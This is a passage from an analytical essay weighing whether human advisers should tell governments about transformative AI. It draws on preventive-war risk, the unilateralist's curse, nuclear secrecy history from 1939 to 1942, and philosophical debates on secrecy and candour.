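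According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to show that a country's known AI systems lack the forbidden capabilities and that it has no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems could require tracking large numbers of chips throughout the country. Each side would also worry that inspectors might learn how to build better AI. Patell and Guest report that chips able to enforce limits on AI could take several years to develop. Governments that wait for a crisis before taking transformative AI seriously may therefore be unable to verify an agreement when they want one.

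### When preparation feeds a race

An adviser cannot choose which part of a briefing a government acts on. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to extend the American lead, through measures such as stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more electricity for data centres. Only two focus on international cooperation. IFP argues that a lead would give the United States time and leverage to manage the risks. The controls would affect China immediately, but China could not be sure that Washington would use the extra time to be careful.

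Other proposals also present safety as a way to compete. The subtitle of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* promises to "Drive American Leadership", and Chorev and Predd want to reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". This may be the best way to interest an administration that wants to win, but officials can then more easily fund the competitive measures and neglect the rest. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* goes further and uses the danger of superintelligence to argue for more cyberattack capabilities, on the grounds that a credible threat of offence is probably the best defence.

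Advisers can reduce this risk by recommending measures that are useful however fast AI develops. Crisis channels, verification research and protection for the nuclear deterrent do not require a country to build AGI sooner. But officials will also hear from companies that want cheaper electricity and fewer rules, and may follow them instead.

### Weighing the harms and benefits

Premise 4 therefore depends on how often an informed government prepares and how often it races. The table compares these two cases with that of a government that knows little about transformative AI. All the figures are invented, and harm is measured on a scale where a major war scores 100.

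| Outcome | Harm | Chance if uninformed | Chance if informed and prepares | Chance if informed and races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | 100 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| War by miscalculation | 100 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Catastrophic AI accident | 60 | 4% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Catastrophic misuse | 40 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Surprise economic or political shock | 10 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| **Expected harm** | | **8.9** | **7.2** | **10.5** |

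With these figures, informing the government is better as long as the chance that it will race is below about 52%. A briefing raises the risk of preventive war in both cases, but below that threshold preparation reduces other dangers by more.

The answer changes if war is much worse than the other outcomes. If a major war scores 1,000 because it would probably be nuclear, informing the government is better only if the chance of a race is below about 15%. Someone who thinks an AI accident could cause human extinction would need to raise the score for an accident too, which would favour briefing a government likely to prepare and count heavily against briefing one likely to race. The comparison also assumes that the government stays uninformed if the adviser says nothing (premise 5).

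Nobody has supplied real figures for such a table, though some estimates exist for separate dangers. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war unlikely, while Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the opposite extreme. But premise 4 requires two estimates for each danger, one if advisers speak and one if they stay silent, because a single forecast of the risk of war would not show how much a briefing changes it.

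No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so there is no close historical precedent. The measures are also largely untested. No one knows how much a better-funded testing centre would reduce the risk of an accident, or whether Chinese leaders would believe an American promise of restraint. The dangers also affect each other. A race could make both accidents and war more likely, and an accident could either start a war or persuade rivals to cooperate.

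Pruet and his co-authors found that none of their interviewees felt confident about predicting the future or knowing the best course of action. They list technical questions that developers could help answer, including when AI will speed up military science and whether computing power will determine how strong a country is. Better answers would narrow the range of plausible forecasts, but would not show how a particular president would react to them.

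Without these figures, premise 4 remains unproven, and so does the opposite claim that informing leaders always does more good than harm. The case for informing them is strongest when it would help them begin measures that take years to prepare and do not speed up AI development, and weakest when a government is already eager to race and is likely to hear only that AI is powerful.

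## Whether silence would keep leaders from finding out

Whether silence would keep a government uninformed, as premise 5 assumes, depends on who stays silent.

| Who stays silent | Who could still tell the leader |
|---|---|
| One adviser | Other advisers, AI companies, the press |
| Everyone who advises governments | AI companies and their former staff, intelligence officers, the press |
| AI developers | Independent researchers, foreign developers, anyone who uses the systems |
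| Everyone in one country | Foreign developers and officials |

A single adviser's silence matters only if the leader trusts that adviser far more than anyone else who might raise the subject. If all advisers stayed silent, the leader would still hear about it from companies that want to sell AI. Silence in one country also would not stop a rival's scientists from briefing their own government.

### The unilateralist's curse

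Suppose 50 people understand how transformative AI may be and could each get a president's attention. Almost all of them favour silence, so each has only a 5% chance of speaking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. The chance that someone does is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem: when any one of many people can release something, someone tends to release it even if most of them think nobody should. This can happen without anyone being reckless or selfish. In the paper's model, everyone wants to serve the common good, but each person misjudges the value of acting by some random amount, and the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. If the true value of acting is below zero by one standard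 deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

A secret is hard to keep when many people know it, even if each person is unlikely to reveal it. To keep the chance of disclosure below 10%, each of the 50 people could have only about a 0.2% chance of speaking. If 1,250 people knew, the same 0.2% chance per person would put the chance of disclosure back at 92%.

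These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues may persuade each other to keep quiet. Hearing the claim from one person may also not be enough to convince a president. If the president would believe it only after hearing it from at least five of the 50, the chance of convincing the president falls to about 10%. The strongest argument for premise 5 is therefore that widespread silence could leave a leader unconvinced, even if the idea was not secret.

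Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should act alone less often. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Those microbiologists could identify one another and meet, which advisers, companies and officials in several countries could hardly do, and many of them have commercial or political reasons to speak. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for the unilateralist's curse can largely escape it, but they need some idea of how many others could speak.

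### What leaders can already hear

AI developers have talked openly about superintelligence for years, partly because they need to attract investors and staff. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports on a 2025 letter whose organisers noted that many leading companies had "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". The signatories included the kind of people presidents consult about war, such as Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser.

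In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). When AI company staff asked Washington that month for the means to slow development, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, warned that society might not be ready for the speed of progress, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. In November his colleague Alexandr Wang published an essay warning that "Superintelligence Is Arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

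Heads of government have also taken up the subject. On 24 September, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the superintelligence race. A day earlier, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) had urged heads of government to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

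American silence would not have kept these warnings from Chinese officials once others had repeated them. Before Xi's September visit to Washington, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard published *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial about the dangers of advanced AI. It cited an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the risk of human extinction within ten years is more than 10%. Chinese officials could read the editorial without an American briefing, though one English-language editorial does not show what Xi believes.

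Even so, newspaper warnings may not reach or persuade leaders, and few of the politicians ControlAI briefed were up to date on AI. An adviser's briefing could therefore still be an attention hazard. Suppose a president has an 80% chance of coming to see AI as decisive without a briefing, and a 90% chance with one. Silence would prevent the belief in one case out of ten. In eight of the ten, the president would form it anyway, without hearing the adviser's doubts or what the adviser knew about the dangers.

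### The attempt to keep fission quiet

In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists tried to stop others from publishing research that could lead to an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, who later persuaded Einstein to write to Roosevelt, led the effort. He had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) quotes his fear that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

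German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. By mid-March 1939, groups at Columbia University in New York and in Paris had found that splitting released some neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, to keep such work secret. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", but he later agreed to delay publication.

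At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Only laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that secrecy was possible.

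Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. His group doubted everyone would keep the agreement, and an American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already made their discovery. They also feared that without credit for new discoveries they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. An AI company that hid its progress might similarly lose investors to a competitor that announced its own.

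On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and the news may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". The plan might have kept the numbers secret for a while, but it could hardly have hidden the idea of a chain reaction, which newspapers were already discussing.

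Bostrom and colleagues give another case from 1939, that of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist then in Poland who realised that a chain reaction might produce a bomb and at first vowed to tell nobody. He confided in colleagues after war broke out, and Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. But Weart traces official British research to a warning that another physicist, George Thomson, gave after the French paper. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the MAUD Committee to a memorandum by Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch. If several people in Britain were reaching the same conclusion, Rotblat's silence would probably not have kept it from the government.

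Secrecy worked better in 1940, when it covered particular results. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which meant that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

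That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones without government help. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The figure's importance is hard to judge because Germany's project also suffered from divisions among its scientists.

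### What Flerov noticed

By 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded from this silence that the United States had a secret project, and a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books notes that he was right. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having neglected the work.

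His reasoning was sound. Suppose he had first thought a secret American project was 10% likely, and that papers would disappear with 80% probability if it existed but only 5% if it didn't. Their disappearance should then have raised his estimate to 64%. Silence reveals less when people have always been secretive, but AI developers talk about their progress constantly, so a sudden silence would look suspicious.

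Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. But the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, later recalled Flerov's letters as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet programme. The entry also lists an article about distorted published versions of the letters, so quotations from them may be inaccurate.

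Soviet leaders had other ways to find out. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) said that a chain reaction was possible, drawing on research mostly published abroad. Then a spy in London passed on the MAUD Committee's report, which reached Moscow in October 1941, about three months after it was written.

Holloway says nobody in Moscow acted on the report at first. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick, and the German army was approaching the city. In September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German research, Stalin approved a small project. He made the bomb his highest priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

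Stalin learned about the atomic bomb project despite American secrecy, but he did not race to build a bomb until he had seen what one could do. Seeing a powerful AI system could have a similar effect on a leader who had ignored every forecast, and advisers could not hide the system by staying silent.

Secrecy can also leave the more open country knowing less than its rival. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that American secrets first interested the Soviet Union in the hydrogen bomb. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet programme until its first test in August 1953. If American advisers stayed silent about AI, Chinese spies might learn what AI companies knew before the president learned it.

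### The cost of finding out late

If leaders will probably find out anyway, an adviser's silence mainly affects when they do and who tells them. A president who first takes AGI seriously during a crisis will have less time to respond. Chips that can enforce limits on AI may take several years to develop, whereas a president can relax safety rules or order sabotage within weeks. Finding out late could therefore rule out many of the safer options while leaving the aggressive ones available.

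The president would also get worse advice, because officials would have made no plans and held no exercises. The president might no longer trust those who had kept quiet, and might listen more to companies that wanted subsidies or officials who had long wanted to confront China.

Rivals may also suspect that a government has been hiding something. Truman told Stalin at Potsdam only that the United States had an unusually destructive weapon, although Stalin already knew about the American bomb project. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman said. But he thinks telling Stalin plainly beforehand might have reduced the bomb's damage to relations between the two countries, though he admits Stalin might have taken even that as a threat.

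The worked example of preventive war suggests that finding out very late could be less dangerous. If war does 0.2 of damage to a leader's side, and the leader learns of the shift only after the chance of winning has fallen to 0.05, fighting is worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the leader has no reason to attack. The risk is greatest when a leader finds out shortly before the shift, while force still seems likely to work.

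Delay can also help if relations between rivals or methods of controlling AI improve in the meantime. With the invented figures in the earlier table of harms, informing a government does more good than harm if the chance that it will race is below about 52%. Suppose that chance is 60% today but would fall to 45% after two years of better relations. An adviser should then consider waiting, provided that the leader would not find out before then and preparations could wait too. But relations may get worse, as the new American chip controls and tariff plans of November 2026 suggest.

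At least one advocate of AI safety changed their mind about silence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They wrote online the following year that they had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI because they feared official interest would bring investment and speed up development. ChatGPT had started a race anyway, so they now saw talking to governments as one of the best ways to avert a catastrophe. They wanted officials to get to know their foreign counterparts and draft treaties in advance, so that governments could act within weeks of a frightening incident.

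The same advocate also wanted officials to get used to the idea of bombing a data centre that broke an international ban, so that every government would understand such a strike as an attempt at mutual survival. Advice like this could still encourage the use of force that silence is meant to prevent.

### Saying less instead of nothing

Advisers could brief leaders in private instead of going public or saying nothing. This would avoid the kind of publicity that may have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. The leader would still be informed, however, so premise 5 supports a private briefing only as a way to keep the information from others. A rival may soon learn of a secret assessment anyway, as the leak of the MAUD report shows.

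Advisers could also brief rival governments together, so that each knew what the other had heard about the shared danger. The United States and China could use their AI talks to hear the same evidence from the same experts. Joint briefings would not depend on premise 5, since they are meant to inform both sides.

Premise 5 is most plausible for particular details. An adviser might describe AI's possible effects on the balance of power without saying how a laboratory had achieved its latest advance. Few people would know such a detail, so the unilateralist's curse would be weaker. If three laboratories knew it and each independently had a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%.

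The physicists also found ways to compensate researchers for not publishing. Szilard suggested extra pay for young researchers who gave up publication, and Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. AI companies could adapt both ideas. But a secret of this kind lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery, and German scientists could have solved their problem with carbon at any time by measuring it correctly.

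## Whether advisers may withhold what they believe

Premise 6 is that advisers are permitted to keep silent, which would need a defence even if silence worked perfectly. Advisers can withhold a belief in several ways, some much harder to justify than others.

| Act | Example | What the minister can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The adviser says AI will not affect the balance of power, while believing that it may | Nothing, unless someone else exposes the lie |
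| Misleading by emphasis | The adviser presents fraud and job losses as the main dangers, while thinking them minor | Very little, because every statement is true |
| Refusing to answer | The adviser says openly that they will not discuss the subject | Ask someone else |
| Not volunteering | The adviser answers the minister's questions and never raises the subject | Ask, if the idea occurs to them |
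| Delaying | The adviser waits until a crisis with China has passed | Act later, if there is still time |

The table runs roughly from the hardest to justify to the easiest. A minister who is openly refused an answer at least knows that something is missing, while one who has never heard of the subject does not know to ask. The adviser's job also matters. An academic who has never worked for a government has no general duty to write to it, but a national security adviser who stays quiet about a possible threat is failing at the work they accepted.

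The risk of war might be a good reason for advisers to wait two weeks for a border crisis to end before telling policymakers what they believe, but it would take a stronger reason to wait for years, and a stronger one still to deny the belief when asked. An adviser who plans only to stay silent can also end up deceiving people. If a minister asks what the government should worry about most, an adviser who is most worried about advanced AI but mentions only fraud and jobs misleads the minister.

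### The best case for silence

True information can do grave harm. Suppose a briefing would raise the chance of a nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point, and the war would kill 100 million people. On average, the briefing would cause 100,000 deaths, and few people would think candour towards a minister justified that. But the adviser must know whether briefing the minister or staying silent is riskier. Silence would cause just as many deaths on average if it made an equally deadly AI accident more likely by the same amount.

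Scientists already withhold some dangerous details. Fermi kept his carbon measurement secret in 1940, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. Governments can usually make policy without such details. A health minister, for example, can fund vaccines and decide who may handle a lethal virus without reading its genetic sequence. But ministers need some idea of how transformative AI may be to decide sensibly how to protect a nuclear deterrent from it, or whether to seek a treaty. Szilard made this distinction in 1939, when he tried to keep neutron measurements out of the journals but, a few months later, persuaded Einstein to tell Roosevelt what they might lead to.

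A defender of withholding could reply that scientists hide the recipe for a virus from people who might release it, and that in premise 1 the leader is the person who might do the harm. This is a serious reply, but it applies only to leaders who are likely to misuse the information, and most of the officials who need to understand AI cannot order an attack.

No one seems to have published a full defence of keeping governments uninformed about transformative AI. *AGI and mainstream culture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close. Its author suggested, without being sure of it, that an arms race would start sooner if the public stopped laughing at AGI and began to see it as a way to take over the world. One reader asked how anyone knew that awareness among top politicians would lead to a race rather than cooperation. Another said that the argument, taken to its extreme, would mean educating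 AGI researchers about the risks and making no effort to tell anyone else.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, another forum essay, distinguishes telling governments how powerful AI under their control could be from warning them about AI that escapes control. Its author published the essay without having decided whether telling governments about that power was a good idea, and wanted people to work it out. Anyone who favoured silence would have a reason not to publish, so the lack of a fuller defence of silence does not show that nobody favours it.

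### Who should judge the risk

Voters choose a government, not its AI advisers, to decide when their country should risk war. An adviser who hides a fact because of what the president might do with it takes part of that decision away from the president, and from the legislators and voters who could hold the president to account.

Keeping policymakers ignorant is also a poor safeguard. Jeff Alstott, the founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, told the ChinaTalk podcast that it is "very dangerous" for policymaking when an audience is deeply ignorant. He added that once officials have formed a view, it can become hard to change their minds, even if they are wrong. This gives advisers a reason to reach officials early, before someone with a cruder message does.

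However, winning an election does not entitle a leader to start an aggressive war, and nobody has to help with one. The objection is also weaker where the leader is a dictator, whom nobody chose. But a dictator's officials may still be the only people who can make their country's AI safer, so keeping them uninformed may still be unwise, even if they have a weak claim to be told.

Critics may also call silence paternalistic. Strictly, paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and a silent adviser may be trying to protect the people who would die in a war rather than the minister. This is a better motive, but the adviser still assumes that the minister is a worse judge of the danger, and an official who has spent a career on nuclear deterrence may be a better one.

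### Could advisers announce the policy?

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that passing the test does not prove a principle is just, and that the test applies to the principle, not to every action taken under it.

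Advisers could hardly announce that they hide AI's importance from leaders who might go to war over it, because the announcement would reveal the secret. But this alone does not make the policy wrong. A police raid on the local mafia is not unjust, even though it would fail if the police announced the date. If a policy must be one that can be made public, the police can pass that test by announcing a general rule that they keep the dates of raids secret.

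The encyclopedia discusses a similar rule for freedom of information requests. An American agency sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal what it is protecting. A public rule can permit such replies if people have openly debated the grounds for secrecy and there are checks on how officials use the rule. A legislature could likewise let laboratories withhold technical recipes and send inspectors to prevent abuse. It is much harder to imagine a legislature authorising advisers to decide what it should know about the balance of power. Inspectors also could not prevent abuse if advisers hid the whole subject, because they would not know what to look for.

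Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. In a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he asked utilitarians to consider how far their advice might influence people to whom it would be dangerous. On his view, it could therefore be right to recommend something in private that it would be wrong to advocate openly. An adviser who worries about an aggressive president is in a similar position.

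Sidgwick went further and said that people who hold this view should keep the view itself fairly secret. In his discussion of lying, he thought that if everyone openly accepted that people may lie when they like, the general feeling against lying would fade and lies would spread. Similarly, one adviser's silence might do little damage, but officials who knew that advisers approved of silence would stop relying on any of them. Advisers who followed Sidgwick would have to conceal both their beliefs about AI and their policy of concealing them. The philosopher David Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

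Bernard Williams, a leading critic, called Sidgwick's position "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* explains that Williams was hinting at how well the position suited colonialism. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), Williams also objected to the distance between the impartial standpoint from which utilitarians justify morality and the dispositions that make people who they are. In practice, an adviser would find it hard to be habitually honest with a minister while calculating each day whether honesty would have the best consequences.

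Williams's label does not fit silence about AI perfectly, because colonial governors hid things from the people they ruled, while these advisers would hide things from rulers. But in a democracy the advisers would also be hiding them from the public, which could otherwise demand that its leaders hold back.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if consequences decide what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Anyone who rejects this has to say that openness matters even when it leads to disaster. But according to *Publicity in morality*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong reasons for transparency in most circumstances. An adviser who used their argument to justify withholding beliefs about AI would have to show that the case is an exception.

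The philosopher Sissela Bok offered tests that an adviser could more easily use. In *Lying* (1978), she began with a presumption against lies. She argued that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, and should be able to defend the lie to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. In *Secrets* (1982), she did not presume against secrecy in general, because people need some to protect their privacy and plans, but she was more suspicious of secrecy combined with power. An adviser who controls what a leader knows about a possible war has a good deal of power, and could begin by asking whether they would be willing to explain their silence to that leader a year later.

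### Advisers' mistakes and interests

Advisers may be wrong about AI, about the leader or about both. Alstott pointed out that experts have sometimes asked people to trust the facts and then been wrong. Other experts can object if an adviser overestimates AI in a briefing, but nobody can correct the mistake if the adviser keeps quiet, and the government then loses good advice because of a danger that does not exist.

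Advisers also have aims of their own. Alstott summed up his RAND centre's mission as "beat China and don't die". An adviser who cares mainly about beating China may be tempted to stress AI's power, while one who cares mainly about survival may be tempted to hide it. Either can deal with that temptation by telling officials what they hope to achieve.

The conflict is sharpest at AI companies. They can gain from warnings that win them subsidies or restrict their competitors, and from silence that spares them regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones, though he saw a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted. This may be sound advice, but his company would bear much of the cost of stronger rules and holds some of the evidence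 that would show whether they are needed. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, was shocked by how much senators and representatives deferred to AI executives in the early days. Such deference makes it harder for officials to notice what a company leaves out.

A company's silence could also hide a domestic danger. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the leaders of a secret project might use superhuman AI to help them take over the US government. This risk is part of the reason its author gave up an earlier view that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race. An employee who kept quiet to prevent a war with China could be helping their employer gain power over the government the employee meant to protect.

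### What happens if officials find out

People who learn that someone approves of concealment have reason to doubt what that person says. Peter Singer, who co-wrote the defence of Sidgwick, was known for arguing that people in rich countries should give away a great deal, but later pushed for a rough target of 10% of total income. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer never abandoned the stricter view and stopped advocating it only because it put people off. Caplan took Singer's paper defending secrecy as strong confirmation. Singer may have had other reasons for the change, but he would find it hard to convince a sceptic of that after defending secrecy in print.

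This loss of trust would be especially harmful when an adviser has good news. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the country's nuclear deterrent would survive a rival's AGI. If it would survive, a candid adviser has a 90% chance of saying so. If it would not, the adviser has a 10% chance of mistakenly saying that it would. Hearing this reassurance should raise the president's estimate to 90%. But if the president has learned that advisers hide bad news to prevent wars, and thinks they would give the same reassurance in 60% of cases where the deterrent would not survive, the estimate should rise only to 60%. Fearon's reasons for calm would therefore do little to restrain a president who suspected the adviser presenting them of hiding bad news.

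### The case for candour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have run the best-known campaign for speaking bluntly about AI's dangers. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Some people who share this fear prefer to talk to officials about safer subjects, such as job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects this selective emphasis.

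He argues that people are good at spotting dishonesty, so an adviser who presses an argument they consider secondary tends to seem confused or evasive, and officials stop trusting them. He also argues that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to the one that matters.

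Soares thinks the evasion is unnecessary. At one dinner, he encouraged people concerned about AI to speak their minds, and the boldest suggestion any of them made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official at the table replied that he worried about AI wiping humanity "completely off the map", perhaps within three years. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments on the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

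These results are encouraging, but seven people are a small sample, and praising a book is easier than changing a policy. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment. He also describes disagreeing with a friend about a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, which the governor vetoed. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He accepts that the veto did not show which of them was right.

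His evidence also concerns the danger of extinction more than military dominance, which is the subject of premise 1. Vice President JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* shows how closely the two can be connected. After reading it, he was unsure whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Soares thought Vance was engaging with the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race. Both readings are plausible, since Vance took the loss of control seriously but still thought about it in terms of rivalry with China.

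Clark found the book too pessimistic but praised its clarity. In the same newsletter issue in which he described the trap facing AI policy advisers, he wrote that "people should say what they think". Karnofsky had some advice on how to say it. One of the messages he wanted people to spread was that AI could harm the people who build it, which gives a government less reason to rush than the message that AI is powerful. An adviser may put that message first. But if a minister asks about military advantage and the adviser mentions only extinction, that is again misleading by emphasis.

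Advocates may also exaggerate. Someone who thinks a minister will ignore a 10% risk of disaster has a motive to call disaster nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares believe their prediction of extinction, so they are not exaggerating, but an adviser who put the risk at 10% and still repeated their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be. Like the silent adviser, this one would choose the minister's beliefs for their effects. The tactic may also fail, since Karnofsky warned that people who poorly understand the danger may later decide that it was overblown and go "full speed ahead". Officials do not need certainty to support precautions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

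### Three hard cases

Two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, have already discussed AGI with specialists from RAND and other organisations, including what warning signs to watch for (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether AI could let China dominate the country. An adviser who thinks this is possible must not say that it is impossible. Refusing to answer would probably alarm the minister more than a careful reply, and would leave out the reasons for doubt. It would be better to say that dominance is possible but far from certain, explain why nuclear weapons would probably still protect the country, and describe the risks of attacking China. If some technical details are too sensitive to share, the adviser can say so.

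Silence is easier to defend if the adviser has good reason to think a particular leader would strike. Suppose a president has told aides that he would bomb Chinese data centres if he became convinced AGI was near. An adviser with new evidence that it is near need not volunteer it, just as nobody has to hand a weapon to a person who has threatened to use it. The adviser could still resign, or tell cabinet members, legislators or military commanders who might restrain him. On Bok's test, lying to the president could be defensible only if no truthful alternative could prevent the attack.

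The adviser needs strong evidence about the leader, because few leaders would strike and false suspicions are easy to form. Suppose one leader in 100 would order an attack after a calibrated briefing, and an adviser recognises nine in ten of these leaders but wrongly suspects one in 20 of the rest. Only about 15% of suspected leaders would order an attack. With nuclear war at stake, 15% may be enough to justify withholding a briefing from a suspected leader. It would not justify keeping the rest of the government uninformed, or withholding briefings from leaders who have given no sign of wanting a war.

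The hardest case may be an adviser who can brief only one of two rivals, as an American can usually speak to Washington but not to Beijing. In RAND's race game, one government's belief in AI's power can be enough to start a race, while restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. The adviser might therefore want to wait until both could hear the same evidence.

More information does not always help rivals stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms race towards a disaster that would ruin both. With very little trust, the firms always race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about the rival can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. When news travels fast enough, stopping becomes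 stable again. In the model, however, both firms know how the danger grows as they advance, so its results do not support leaving one rival ignorant of that danger. Clark concluded that AI companies should share more about their work, in ways that others can verify.

The American adviser could publish whatever is not secret, so that Chinese officials could read it too, and propose a joint briefing in the talks between the two governments. If Beijing had agreed to hold one next month, it would be reasonable to wait for it. But if no joint briefing is planned, waiting would leave Washington uninformed for as long as Beijing refused to listen.
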